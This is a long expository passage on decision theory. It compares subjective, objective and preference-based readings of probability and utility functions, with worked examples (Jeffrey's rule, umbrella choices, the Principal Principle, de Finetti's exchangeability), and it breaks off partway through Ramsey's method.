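# Probability and utility functions as one agent's beliefs and desires at a single time

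## One person's beliefs and desires written as two functions

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with what the agent believes and wants. It describes the agent with a probability function, which assigns numbers to propositions such as "it will rain this afternoon", and a utility function, which assigns numbers to the ways things might turn out. Economists, statisticians and philosophers all use these functions but disagree about what the numbers stand for. On the subjective reading, both functions describe a single mind at a single moment. The probability function records how strongly the agent believes each proposition, and the utility function records how strongly the agent desires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents this reading as the standard interpretation for choices in which people have to rely on their own estimates of what will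 happen. On another view, a probability is a fact about the world, like the half-life of an atom, and a utility is a fact about how well someone's life is going.

### The definitions

A probability function obeys three axioms. Every proposition gets a number from 0 to 1. A logically true proposition gets 1. If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B. So the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, and anyone who gives rain 0.3 must give no rain 0.7. On the subjective reading, P(A) is the agent's credence in A, the degree to which she believes it. Elliott writes in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* that the idea that beliefs come in degrees is now commonplace, though some philosophers still reject it. The axioms don't require the agent to give rain 0.3 in particular. A neighbour who has seen the same forecast and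 gives rain 0.6 also obeys them, provided she gives no rain 0.4.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. If S₁ to Sₙ are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual, then

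EU(option) = P(S₁) × U(outcome in S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(outcome in Sₙ).

Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, illustrates this with a traveller who can walk to an appointment and arrive a little late, or take a bus that will be early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. The traveller gives heavy traffic a probability of one half. Taking the bus has a utility of −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, and walking has a utility of −1 either way. The expected utility of the bus is therefore −0.5, which is higher than the −1 for walking. The theory's central principle is that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which here is the bus.

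Utility numbers have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Amsterdam, and places Bangkok three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The utilities 0, 0.75 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so the new numbers represent the same desires.

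### What utility measures

The word "utility" is easy to misunderstand because it has been used for two different ideas. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of modern utilitarianism, were drawn both to the view that only pleasure has moral value and to the view that people pursue only their own pleasure. They used "utility" for both, and many writers still use it for welfare. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses it only for motivation, defining the utility of an outcome as the extent to which the agent wants it to obtain. In this sense, a mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children, or a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades, can be maximising expected utility. Whether people ever really act like that is a psychological question that the definition doesn't settle.

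"Desire" must likewise be read broadly, to cover duty, habit, bodily craving, terror, and the wish to be a certain kind of person, including motives the agent is unaware of. Someone who drags herself out of a warm bed because she promised to is, in this sense, doing what she most desires. The textbook combines all these motives into one number, rather than keeping separate scales for moral and emotional considerations, because a person facing a decision makes one choice. She cannot take one option on moral grounds and another on emotional grounds, so the motives must somehow combine into an overall ranking. The textbook concedes that the precision of the resulting numbers is an idealisation.

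Calling an outcome high-utility for a person does not endorse it. Someone in an abusive relationship may act fully in line with her desires, and an onlooker can still say she should have different ones.

### Two labels, an agent and a time

If the functions describe a mind, each needs a label for the agent and one for the time. When it is clear who the agent is, the functions are usually written P_t and U_t, for her credences and utilities at time t. Textbooks mostly omit the subscript, which is harmless in a calculation about one decision at one moment. But different people care about different things, and, as Bradley observes in discussing how to set up a decision problem, what matters to one person also varies with time and context.

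The axioms apply to the pair at each time separately. If P_Monday(rain) is 0.3, then P_Monday(no rain) must be 0.7. If P_Tuesday(rain) is 0.1, then P_Tuesday(no rain) must be 0.9. No axiom connects the 0.3 with the 0.1. A person could go to bed with a credence of 0.3 in rain, wake up with 0.95 for no reason, and satisfy the probability axioms both times.

Anyone who thinks an agent has gone wrong by changing her beliefs or desires overnight needs a further principle. Philosophers call a requirement on how attitudes fit together at one time a synchronic norm, and a requirement that links attitudes at different times a diachronic norm. The best-known diachronic norm is conditionalization, the rule that on learning E and nothing more, the new credence in A should equal the old credence in A given E. One can accept the probability axioms without this rule, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey did.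 In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he said he was not a Bayesian if the word means someone who always updates by conditionalization. Any limit on how desires may change would also be an addition to the axioms. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds conditionalization to its model of a rational agent as a separate assumption, and leaves open whether the model should also limit how an agent's most basic desires may change.

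### Jeffrey's rule

In the bus example, belief and desire had different objects: the traveller had credences about traffic and desires about arriving early or late. Jeffrey dropped this division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), where both attitudes attach to propositions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A person can have a view on whether it will rain and also on how welcome rain would be. Her own actions are propositions that she has the power to make true.

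How, then, do utilities of related propositions fit together? They cannot follow the addition rule for probabilities. Suppose a picnic may take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park, an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and someone likes Alder and Buckeye equally. Learning that it will be in one of the two should please her exactly as much as learning that it will be in Alder. Adding the utilities would make the vaguer news twice as good. If she likes Alder more than Buckeye, "Alder or Buckeye" should fall somewhere between them, and nearer to whichever she thinks more likely. Jeffrey's rule makes this exact. For incompatible A and B, at least one of which has a probability above 0,

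U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

If Alder has utility 10 and probability 0.4, and Buckeye has utility 4 and probability 0.1, then "Alder or Buckeye" has utility (4 + 0.4) / 0.5 = 8.8. Without the division by 0.5, the result would be 4.4. Unlikely propositions would then have utilities near 0 just because they are unlikely, even if the agent very much wanted them to be true.

The formula for expected utility follows from this rule. "I take the bus" is logically equivalent to "I take the bus and traffic is heavy, or I take the bus and traffic is light". Applying the rule to the two halves gives an average of their utilities, each weighted by the probability of that traffic given that the agent takes the bus. If her choice has no bearing on the traffic, this is the same as the earlier calculation.

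Jeffrey also adopted a convention for the zero point: a tautology, a proposition true as a matter of logic, has utility 0. "Either it will rain or it won't" is certain already, so there is nothing in it to hope for or to dread. Things the agent would welcome then have positive utilities and things she would rather avoid have negative ones. Since A and not-A together make a tautology, the rule yields

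P(A)U(A) + P(not-A)U(not-A) = 0.

This zero point depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose that on Monday an agent gives rain on Saturday a probability of 0.3 and ranks a dry Saturday 10 units above a wet one. By the equation, the dry Saturday has utility 3 and the wet one −7. On Tuesday a better forecast lowers her probability of rain to 0.1, so the utilities become 1 and −9. The gap is still 10, because she cares about the weather as much as before. The dry Saturday's utility has fallen by two units because she now expects it more, and if she became certain of it, its utility would be 0. A statement that a dry Saturday has utility 3 for her is therefore incomplete unless it gives the day on which it was true.

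A utility function over all propositions partly reflects the agent's beliefs. To isolate the part that doesn't, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes basic desires from derived ones. Wanting a hammer in order to hang a picture is a derived desire, because it depends on a belief about hammers. Wanting a headache to stop is usually basic. Suppose each outcome is described fully enough to settle everything the agent ultimately cares about. The utilities of these outcomes then make up what the book calls her intrinsic utility function. Any credences can be combined with any intrinsic utilities, and Jeffrey's rule then determines the utilities of all less specific propositions.

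### An umbrella on Monday and Tuesday

A woman decides each morning whether to take an umbrella to work. On Monday and Tuesday, she values the four possible outcomes as follows, on an arbitrary scale that does not use Jeffrey's zero.

| Outcome | Utility on Monday | Utility on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| No rain, no umbrella | 10 | 10 |
| No rain, umbrella | 8 | 8 |
| Rain, umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Rain, no umbrella | 0 | −20 |

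On Monday her credence in rain is 0.3. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she takes it.

By Tuesday the forecast has improved, and her credence in rain is 0.1. But she has woken up with a cold and now dreads getting soaked, which has a utility of −20. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so she takes it again.

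Suppose a friend packs her bag on Tuesday. He knows her latest view of the weather but relies on what she said on Monday about not minding the wet. With Tuesday's probabilities and Monday's utilities, taking the umbrella scores 7.8 and leaving it scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. He leaves the umbrella at home, which she would not have done on either day. His probabilities were accurate for Tuesday and his utilities for Monday, but she never held both at the same time. The opposite mixture, Monday's probabilities with Tuesday's utilities, leads to the right act but exaggerates the case for it. Taking the umbrella scores 7.4 and leaving it scores 1, a margin of 6.4, while her actual margins were 0.4 and 0.8.

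The friend has broken no axiom. If the four outcomes settle everything she cares about, any credence in rain is consistent with any four utilities, so only the dates reveal the error in his mixed pair. But a mixed pair can be inconsistent if it includes utilities for less specific propositions. In the Saturday example, Monday's utilities were −7 for rain and 3 for no rain. Weighting them by Tuesday's credences of 0.1 and 0.9 gives the tautology "rain or no rain" a utility of 2, but Monday's utility function assigns it 0, so the pair violates Jeffrey's rule.

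Both functions changed between Monday and Tuesday, but she acts the same way on both mornings, so someone who only watched her leave the house might conclude that nothing had changed. Her choice depends on whether her credence in rain is above a threshold set by her utilities. The two options tie at a credence of 0.25 with Monday's utilities and at 1/14, or about 0.07, with Tuesday's. Her credence was a little above the threshold each day. An observer could explain her acts equally well by supposing that her credence stayed at 0.3 and she never caught a cold.

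Each day's utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, so saying that rain without an umbrella "fell from 0 to −20" assumes that the other three outcomes kept their values and so provide a common scale. A ratio of differences in utility avoids this problem because it does not depend on the zero or unit.

Without an umbrella, the difference in utility between staying dry and getting soaked was 10 on Monday, five times the nuisance of carrying an umbrella on a dry day, which was 2. On Tuesday the difference was 30, fifteen times that nuisance. These ratios are the same whatever the units.

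Whether the cold changed her basic desires depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we split "rain, no umbrella" into getting soaked and staying well, worth 4, and getting soaked and falling badly ill, worth −36. If on Monday she thinks a soaking has a 0.1 chance of making her ill, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−36) = 0. If the cold raises that credence to 0.6, the result is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−36) = −20. These are the two figures in the table. If this is what happened, she learned something about her health that changed a derived desire and left her basic desires as they were. She may instead simply hate cold rain more when her head aches, in which case her intrinsic utilities changed.

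### The date of a desire and the date of its object

The subscript marks when the woman has an attitude, but the proposition her attitude is about can also include a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the proposition that it rains at time t as the set of all possible worlds in which it rains at t, so the date of the rain is part of the proposition. U_Monday(dry on Saturday) and U_Friday(dry on Saturday) are attitudes on different days to the same proposition, while U_Monday(dry on Sunday) is an attitude on Monday to a different one. The proposition can also be about the past, as when someone hopes on Monday that a letter arrived on Sunday.

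Confusing the time when someone has a desire with the time of what she desires makes constant desires look as if they change. Bradley, following the philosopher John Broome, points out that an action's consequences may be spread over times, places and people. A cold beer, for example, is good in the evening and bad first thing in the morning. At noon, someone can want a beer that evening and be averse to having one the next morning. She holds both attitudes at once, without changing her mind, and a single utility function can represent both.

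*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Emily, who cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one and buys the red one more or less at random. A little later, she turns down £1 to swap it for the blue one. If the objects of desire are mugs, her utilities must have changed after the purchase. If they are propositions, her utilities may not have changed, because getting the red mug and giving up a red mug she already owns are different propositions, and she may have been averse to the second all along. Her two choices are consistent with both descriptions, but defining utility over goods, as economists tend to do, allows only the first.

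Sometimes a desire changes while its object stays the same. The textbook's example is ordering the evening's drinks in advance, when you can't change the order later. While sober, you prefer one drink to none or two, but after one drink you often prefer to have another. Both preferences concern the same evening, so adding a date to the proposition won't reconcile them, and the utility function's time subscript has to mark the difference. The textbook notes that one might argue that a rational agent should here be guided by the desires she will have as a result of her choice. On the subjective reading, the expected utility of an order placed at six o'clock uses the utilities she has at six. Her later wishes count only to the extent that she cares at six whether she will be content at nine.

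## Probability and utility as facts outside the person

A physicist who gives a radium atom a probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year means to describe the atom, and she would expect the figure to hold even if nobody had ever had an opinion about radium. A detective who calls a suspect's guilt probable on the evidence also seems to mean more than that she feels confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes physical probability and evidential support from an agent's degree of confidence. Its author, Alan Hájek, thinks philosophers will probably keep all three notions.

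Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and records 512 heads, a frequency of 0.512. She then tosses it once more and covers it with a cup before anyone can look. An observer who is sure that the coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it shows heads. But the coin has already landed, so the chance of heads is now either 1 or 0. The three numbers don't conflict, because the frequency describes the first 1,000 tosses, the chance depends on how the coin now lies, and the credence measures how confident the observer is.

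### Frequencies

John Venn, a Victorian logician, identified probability with an actual proportion. On his view, if a coin is tossed 1,000 times in all and lands heads 512 times, the probability of heads is 0.512, which anyone can check by counting. This view fits much of everyday statistics and doesn't assume hidden tendencies or degrees of belief.

Equating probability with observed frequency fails most obviously in short series. A coin that is never tossed would have no probability of heads, and a coin that lands heads on its only toss would have a probability of 1, whatever its shape. Even in long series, the two usually differ. A fair coin tossed a million times has a probability of only about 0.0008 of landing heads exactly half the time. In 1,000 tosses, it will miss 500 heads by 12 or more about 47 per cent of the time, so 512 heads is no reason to suspect bias.

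Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises therefore turned to the limit that a frequency approaches as trials continue without end. Von Mises wrote in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* that the only aim of probability theory is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events. He called the endless sequences that have probabilities "collectives". In a collective of coin tosses, the frequency of heads approaches a limit, and the limit is the same in any endless subsequence that someone picks by a rule using only earlier results. A sequence of alternating heads and tails has a limit of 1/2 but is not a collective, because a gambler who bet on heads after each tail would always win. The definition makes precise the idea that no betting system can beat a game of chance.

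No coin lasts for ever, though, so the limit has to belong to an imaginary continuation of the real tosses. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, objects that the tosses might have continued in countless ways, with different frequencies, so there is no single sequence that would have occurred. A finite record, such as 512 heads in 1,000 tosses, is also compatible with every possible limit.

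Von Mises's account also assigns no probability to a single event. Broad (1937), in *Critical Notices*, pointed out that on this definition we can ask for the probability of throwing a six with a certain die, but not for the probability of throwing one on a particular occasion. Von Mises accepted this, and held that "probability of death" means nothing when applied to one person.

A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know her own probability of survival. She can use the survival rate of a group of similar patients, but she belongs to many groups with different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek illustrates it with his own probability of living to 80, since he is a man, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. Narrowing the class to people who resemble him in every respect doesn't solve the problem, because he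 would then be the only member and the frequency would be 0 or 1.

### Propensities

Quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to single events, such as a probability of 1/2 that a particular radium atom will decay within 1,600 years. To make sense of such probabilities, Karl Popper proposed that an experimental set-up has a propensity, a physical tendency to produce certain outcomes. For a coin, the set-up includes the tosser, the air and the landing surface. "The chance of heads is 0.5" is then true because of the set-up's physical features, even if the coin will only ever be tossed once. The same tendency would explain why frequencies are stable when people repeat an experiment. *Single-case probabilities* (1991) argues that no other objective account makes proper sense of single cases.

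The best candidates for probabilities outside the person come from physics. Loewer describes a version of quantum mechanics in which a wave function gives the mathematical description of a system's state. The wave function evolves deterministically, except that at any moment it has a chance, fixed by the laws, of collapsing into a narrower one. Lewis thinks coin tosses are chancy too, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance between the coin and the air.

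Propensities are harder to define. In his early work, Popper explained a die's propensity of 1/6 to land six as a disposition to land six with that frequency in the long run. Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, objects that this presupposes a guaranteed connection between probabilities and frequencies, and no such connection exists. A fair die could keep landing six. If we say instead that the frequency would *very probably* be close to 1/6, our explanation of probability is circular.

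Ronald Giere and others leave out the long run and treat 1/6 as the strength of a tendency in the single throw. Critics find this as empty as the explanation by Molière's doctor that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". It is also unclear why such tendencies should obey the probability axioms. A sick patient may have a tendency to test positive, but it makes little sense to say that a positive test has a tendency to have come from a sick patient. Yet the probability calculus allows both conditional probabilities. Paul Humphreys raised this puzzle in the 1980s. In *Probability, interpretations of* (1998), he concludes that each approach to probability is better seen as having its own subject matter, which determines the calculus it needs.

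Lewis later tried to ground chances in what actually happens without equating them with frequencies. On this "best-system" account, the chances are the probabilities in whichever theory best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with the whole history of the universe. A law covering many kinds of atom can then assign a chance of decay to an atom of a very rare kind. Hájek worries that the whole history might be misleading, as nine heads in ten tosses of a fair coin would be.

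### Support from evidence

The evidence in a murder case may support one suspect's guilt more strongly than another's, even though there is no long run of identical murders from which to calculate a frequency. Rudolf Carnap tried to make such relations of support as exact as deductive logic. On his account, "this evidence supports that hypothesis to degree 2/3" is true in roughly the way that "these premises entail that conclusion" is true, whatever anyone believes.

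Carnap's method starts by giving a weight to every complete description of a small world. Three tosses of a coin, for example, have eight possible sequences of results. His preferred measure gives a weight of 1/4 to each possible number of heads (none, one, two or three) and divides it equally among the sequences with that number. So three heads in a row gets 1/4, and each of the three sequences with exactly two heads gets 1/12. The sequences that begin with heads have a total weight of 1/2, and those that also end with heads have a total of 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. Heads on the first toss therefore supports heads on the third to degree 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, compared with 1/2 before any tosses.

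If we instead give each of the eight sequences a weight of 1/8, the answer is 1/2 before and after the first toss, and even a long run of heads would not change it. Both ways of dividing the weight look fair. Carnap preferred the one that permits learning because it was simple and natural, but infinitely many others also permit learning, at different speeds. He later accepted a family of measures, with a parameter controlling how slowly evidence takes effect. If logic doesn't fix that parameter, it is hard to see how the resulting probabilities are a matter of logic.

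A similar problem arises whenever we share probability equally among possibilities. For a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, the probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over lengths, but 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey objected more bluntly to the logical theory of John Maynard Keynes, an earlier defender of the approach. Ramsey said that he could not perceive the probability relations the theory described, and that other people disagreed about them.

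Timothy Williamson keeps the objective relation between evidence and hypothesis but drops the claim that it belongs to logic. He starts from a function that measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. For him, the evidential probability of a hypothesis is its probability under that function given the total evidence. He separates evidential support from actual belief, arguing that present evidence can count strongly against a hypothesis even if everyone is irrationally certain that it is true. But he declines to define the starting function, and sceptics doubt that there is one.

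### How chance guides belief

Accepting that credences exist doesn't commit anyone to rejecting chance. Lewis counted himself a subjectivist and believed in both, and he linked them with a rule that he called the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable initial credence function, the credences someone could reasonably start with before getting any evidence. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and let E be any evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible" at t. Then

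C(A | X and E) = x.

A person who is sure that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, and has only admissible evidence, should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. If she is unsure of the chance, she should average the possible chances, weighted by her credence in each. In one of Lewis's examples, she has a credence of 0.27 that the chance is 0.5, 0.22 that it is 0.35, and 0.51 that it is 0.8. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62. The coin has only one chance of landing heads, and her credence differs from all three values she thinks that chance could have.

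Evidence is admissible if it affects her credence in the outcome only by affecting her credences about its chance. Evidence that the coin has a displaced centre of mass and landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses is admissible. It should normally make her doubt that the chance of heads is 0.5, but if she remains certain that it is 0.5, even unreasonably, her credence in heads should remain 0.5 as well. Testimony from a reliable witness who saw the toss land heads is inadmissible. It should make her nearly certain of heads, though she is as sure as before that the chance just before the toss was 0.5. In Loewer's short definition, inadmissible information about an event is information over and above what bears on its chance.

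Lewis does not fully define admissible evidence. He suggests that facts about history up to time t are admissible as a rule, and so are hypotheses about how chances depend on history. The exceptions would be odd pieces of history, such as the testimony of a time traveller who has already seen the toss. Which evidence is admissible matters because the principle would be empty if none were and inconsistent if all of it were. In *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, Meacham (2005) complains that philosophers have not agreed on which evidence is admissible, and that Lewis's theory does not fit the chances in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat by the motion of particles.

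### The date of a chance

Chances change over time. In Lewis's example, you enter a labyrinth at 11:00 and toss a coin at every fork. At the start, your chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42 per cent. By 11:30 you have strayed into a bad region and the chance has fallen to 26 per cent. By 11:45 you are close and it is 78 per cent. You arrive at 11:49, and because "What's past is no longer chancy," as Lewis puts it, the chance stays at 100 per cent from then on.

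These chances can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a friend outside knows that the chance at 11:00 was 42 per cent and has heard nothing since. At 11:45 the chance that you will reach the centre by noon is 78 per cent, but her credence is still 42 per cent, and she has made no error. A chance is dated by how far events have gone, and her credence by when she holds it. The sentence "At 11:45 she believed that at 11:00 you had a 42 per cent chance of arriving by noon" therefore gives separate times for the belief, the chance and the arrival.

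Lewis shows that chances change by a rule much like conditionalization. The later chance of A is the earlier chance of A given everything that has happened in between. A person who conditionalizes uses only what she has learned in that time, so the chance of A can change while her credence in A stays the same.

The coin under the cup went through the same change in one toss. Suppose it was fair and landed heads.

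| | Just before the toss | Under the cup | After someone lifts the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that this toss lands heads | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency in the earlier 1,000 tosses | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Observer's credence in heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the Principal Principle, the observer's credence is 0.5 whether she uses the chance before the toss or the present chance. She is sure that the chance before the toss was 0.5, and while the cup is down she has no inadmissible evidence. She is also sure that the present chance is either 1 or 0, and she divides her credence equally between them, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Lifting the cup changes her credence but not the present chance.

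### De Finetti's reply to the frequentist

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that probability was nothing more than credence, and defined a person's probability for an event by the rate at which she would bet on it. A frequentist will ask why sensible people's probabilities then end up so close to observed frequencies. De Finetti's answer relies on a property of credences that he called exchangeability. A person's credences about a series of tosses are exchangeable if her credence in a sequence depends only on how many heads it contains. For example, she is as confident of heads, heads, tails as of tails, heads, heads.

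Suppose her credences are exchangeable and, for any number of tosses, she considers every total number of heads equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. She then sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. How confident should she be that the next toss will land heads?

- Ten tosses have 11 possible totals, from 0 to 10 heads, so she began with a credence of 1/11 in 7 heads. There are 120 orders in which 7 heads can come, so her credence in the exact sequence she saw was 1/11 × 1/120 = 1/1,320.
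- Eleven tosses have 12 possible totals, and 8 heads can come in 165 orders. Her credence in the sequence she saw followed by another head was therefore 1/12 × 1/165 = 1/1,980.
- Her credence in heads next, given what she has seen, is 1/1,980 divided by 1/1,320, which is 8/12, or about 0.67.

In general, after s heads in n tosses the answer is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The calculation uses only her credences about sequences of tosses, not any chance that the coin might have.

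A more cautious person might start as if she had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, so that after s heads in n tosses her credence in heads is (s + 50)/(n + 100). She and the less cautious person disagree a good deal after ten tosses and very little after ten thousand.

| Observed result | Credence in heads next, uniform prior | Credence in heads next, cautious prior |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.518 |
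| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.682 |
| 7,000 heads in 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.698 |

De Finetti also proved that if someone's credences are exchangeable however long the sequence, they match those of a person who thinks the coin has some fixed but unknown chance of heads, with each toss independent of the rest, and who spreads her credence over the possible chances. He concluded that we can do without the unknown chance. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, credits exchangeability with connecting frequency to degree of belief and so getting statisticians to consider subjectivism.

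The reply depends on the credences a person starts with. Someone who starts out certain that the tosses are independent, each with a 0.5 probability of heads, also has exchangeable credences, but she will still give heads 0.5 after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Someone who suspects that the coin alternates between heads and tails does not have exchangeable credences, because her credence in a sequence depends on its order. De Finetti's axioms permit both. He can explain why people with open-minded, exchangeable credences come to follow the frequencies, but not why everyone ought to have such credences.

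Lewis can explain the same learning while holding that chances exist. By the Principal Principle, we should expect 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses much more if the chance of heads is near 0.7, so most people's credence will shift to chances near 0.7 when they see that result. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show whether chances exist. Lewis argues that they do because scientists speak of the chance that a tritium atom will decay, and we have no good reason to treat this as a confusion. Spohn, in *Chance and Necessity*, looks for a position between Lewis's and de Finetti's, reinterpreting de Finetti so that chance is a projection of our credences onto the world.

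### Only one rational credence

Carnap's preferred measure also gives a probability of 8/12 for heads on the next toss after 7 heads in 10 tosses, if the language describes only heads and tails. For de Finetti, 8/12 is the degree of belief of someone who started from a uniform prior, and a person with another prior can disagree without being irrational. Carnap, in his early view, took 8/12 to measure how strongly the ten results support another head.

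Some philosophers accept that probabilities are credences but hold that a body of evidence permits only one rational credence in each proposition. Hájek calls this the Uniqueness Thesis and places it at the far end of a spectrum of views known as objective Bayesianism, most of which are less strict. If it is true, two people with the same evidence can't rationally disagree about the next toss. But the number still describes a state of mind, and it still needs a date because people gain evidence over time. (Some philosophers go on to let present evidence fix present credence without any reference to earlier credences.)

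Von Mises denied that a probability describes anyone's state of mind, rational or otherwise. His claim differs from the Uniqueness Thesis, which says that the evidence leaves no room for personal opinion. Someone can accept that thesis and think that there are no chances in the world, so arguments for it do not show that probability is a physical fact. A person who believes in chances can also think that reasonable people may disagree about what they are.

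### Utility as pleasure, welfare or moral value

"This outcome has a utility of 5 for her" can also describe something other than how strongly she wants the outcome. If utility is pleasure, the number measures how much more pleasure than pain the outcome brings her. If utility is welfare, it measures how well her life goes, which may depend on health or friendship as well as pleasant feelings. If utility is moral value, it measures how good the outcome is according to a correct moral theory, which may take everyone into account. Pleasure is a mental state, so it lies outside the person only in the sense that how much she enjoys something is a separate fact from how much she wants it.

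The best reason to want an objective utility comes from ethics, where we have to compare people. A familiar argument for redistribution is that an extra £1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. If the rich person loses 1 unit and the poor person gains 3, the total rises by 2. But if the numbers represent only each person's own desires, the unit for each is arbitrary. We could multiply all the rich person's utilities by 10 and represent her desires just as well, but the total would then fall by 7. The argument needs a common scale, which facts about pleasure or welfare might supply. A defender of the subjective reading has to find some other way to compare the strength of different people's desires, or do without such totals.

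An objective reading also helps when one person chooses for another. A doctor treating an unconscious patient has to ask what would be good for the patient, and can't find that out from a record of the doctor's own desires.

As accounts of rational choice, though, the objective readings lead us to criticise the wrong thing. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers someone who gives up some of her own good to reduce other people's pain. A cold-hearted critic may call her irrational, but his complaint is about her goals, since her beliefs are accurate and she has chosen an effective way to get what she wants. If we defined utility as her own pleasure or welfare, we would have to say that she had failed to maximise expected utility, as if she had reasoned badly about what to do.

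A person may strongly desire something that isn't good for her, for several reasons. She may want a medicine because she falsely believes that it will cure her. This desire is derived from her belief, and learning the truth would normally remove it. A person in an abusive relationship may know that she is being hurt and still want above all to please her partner, who has manipulated her into wanting this. Learning more facts may not change her desire, because the problem is in what she basically wants. People can also desire things that happen after they die. A novelist may long for her last book to be published after her death, when it can bring her no pleasure. Its publication may still be good for her if welfare consists in getting what one wants, but not if only experiences count.

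Jeffrey's rule does not require a person to want an outcome less when she becomes certain that it is bad for her. That requirement would need a further principle linking her desires to her good, as the Principal Principle links credence to chance. Her desire and the good it leads to can also occur at different times, since the pleasure of a drink may come hours after the desire that led her to order it.

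The expected utility formula also works with objective quantities. The textbook suggests that we could use it to work out what someone morally ought to do under uncertainty by replacing the person's desires with the moral value of each outcome. Or a company's directors could take their utilities from the goal of raising shareholder value, and their probabilities from the information they share. The calculation may be useful to them even if none of them has those credences or cares about the share price.

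## Beliefs and desires as a summary of preferences

Some philosophers and many economists think that a single person's probabilities and utilities, like the company's, need not describe anyone's state of mind. They treat a woman's credence of 0.6 in rain and her utility of 8 for a dry walk as part of a compact description of her preferences among options. They make no further claim about feelings of confidence or longing, or about anything in her head that causes her preferences.

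In *Decision Theory*, Lara Buchak (2016) separates two ideas that this view combines. Constructivism holds that preferences define the utility function rather than merely helping us discover it. Formalism holds that the function is just a convenient way to write down a ranking and corresponds to nothing psychologically real. Functionalists accept constructivism but reject formalism, because they think utility is a real mental quantity defined partly by its role in preference. Buchak notes that philosophers widely take the probability function to represent beliefs, so formalism about both functions is more radical than formalism about utility alone.

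The best argument for the view is that preferences can be tested. A person may know by introspection that she is fairly confident of rain, but she can't feel the difference between a credence of 0.60 and one of 0.63. Her choices can reveal it. Suppose she can choose between 0.61 units of utility for certain and a bet that pays 1 unit if it rains and nothing otherwise. She will prefer the bet if her credence is 0.63 and the sure thing if it is 0.60. Without such a test, it would be hard to say what the difference between the two credences meant.

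A ranking of propositions by confidence would omit how much more confident someone is in one than in another. Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain ranks the two in the same order as someone with 0.9 and 0.1, but only the second would pay 0.8 for the bet on rain. Elliott prefers to explain credences by their connection with desires and preferences partly because standard theories of rational belief and choice rely on such differences. He still thinks of credences as real attitudes, which people may have without being aware of them.

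### Ramsey's method

We can infer an agent's credence from its choices between gambles only if we already know its utilities for the prizes, and we can infer those utilities only if we already know the credence. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Frank Ramsey showed how to avoid this circularity.

He starts with an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth makes no difference in itself to the agent. For most people, "the serial number on this banknote is even" is ethically neutral. "My team wins tonight" is not neutral for a fan, who would enjoy a prize more if it came with a victory. Let p be the proposition about the banknote, and take a woman who prefers a week in Lisbon to a week at home. Offer her a choice between "Lisbon if p, home if not" and "home if p, Lisbon if not". If she is indifferent, her credence in p is 1/2. To see why, write x for her credence. Indifference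 means that

xU(Lisbon) + (1 − x)U(home) = xU(home) + (1 − x)U(Lisbon),

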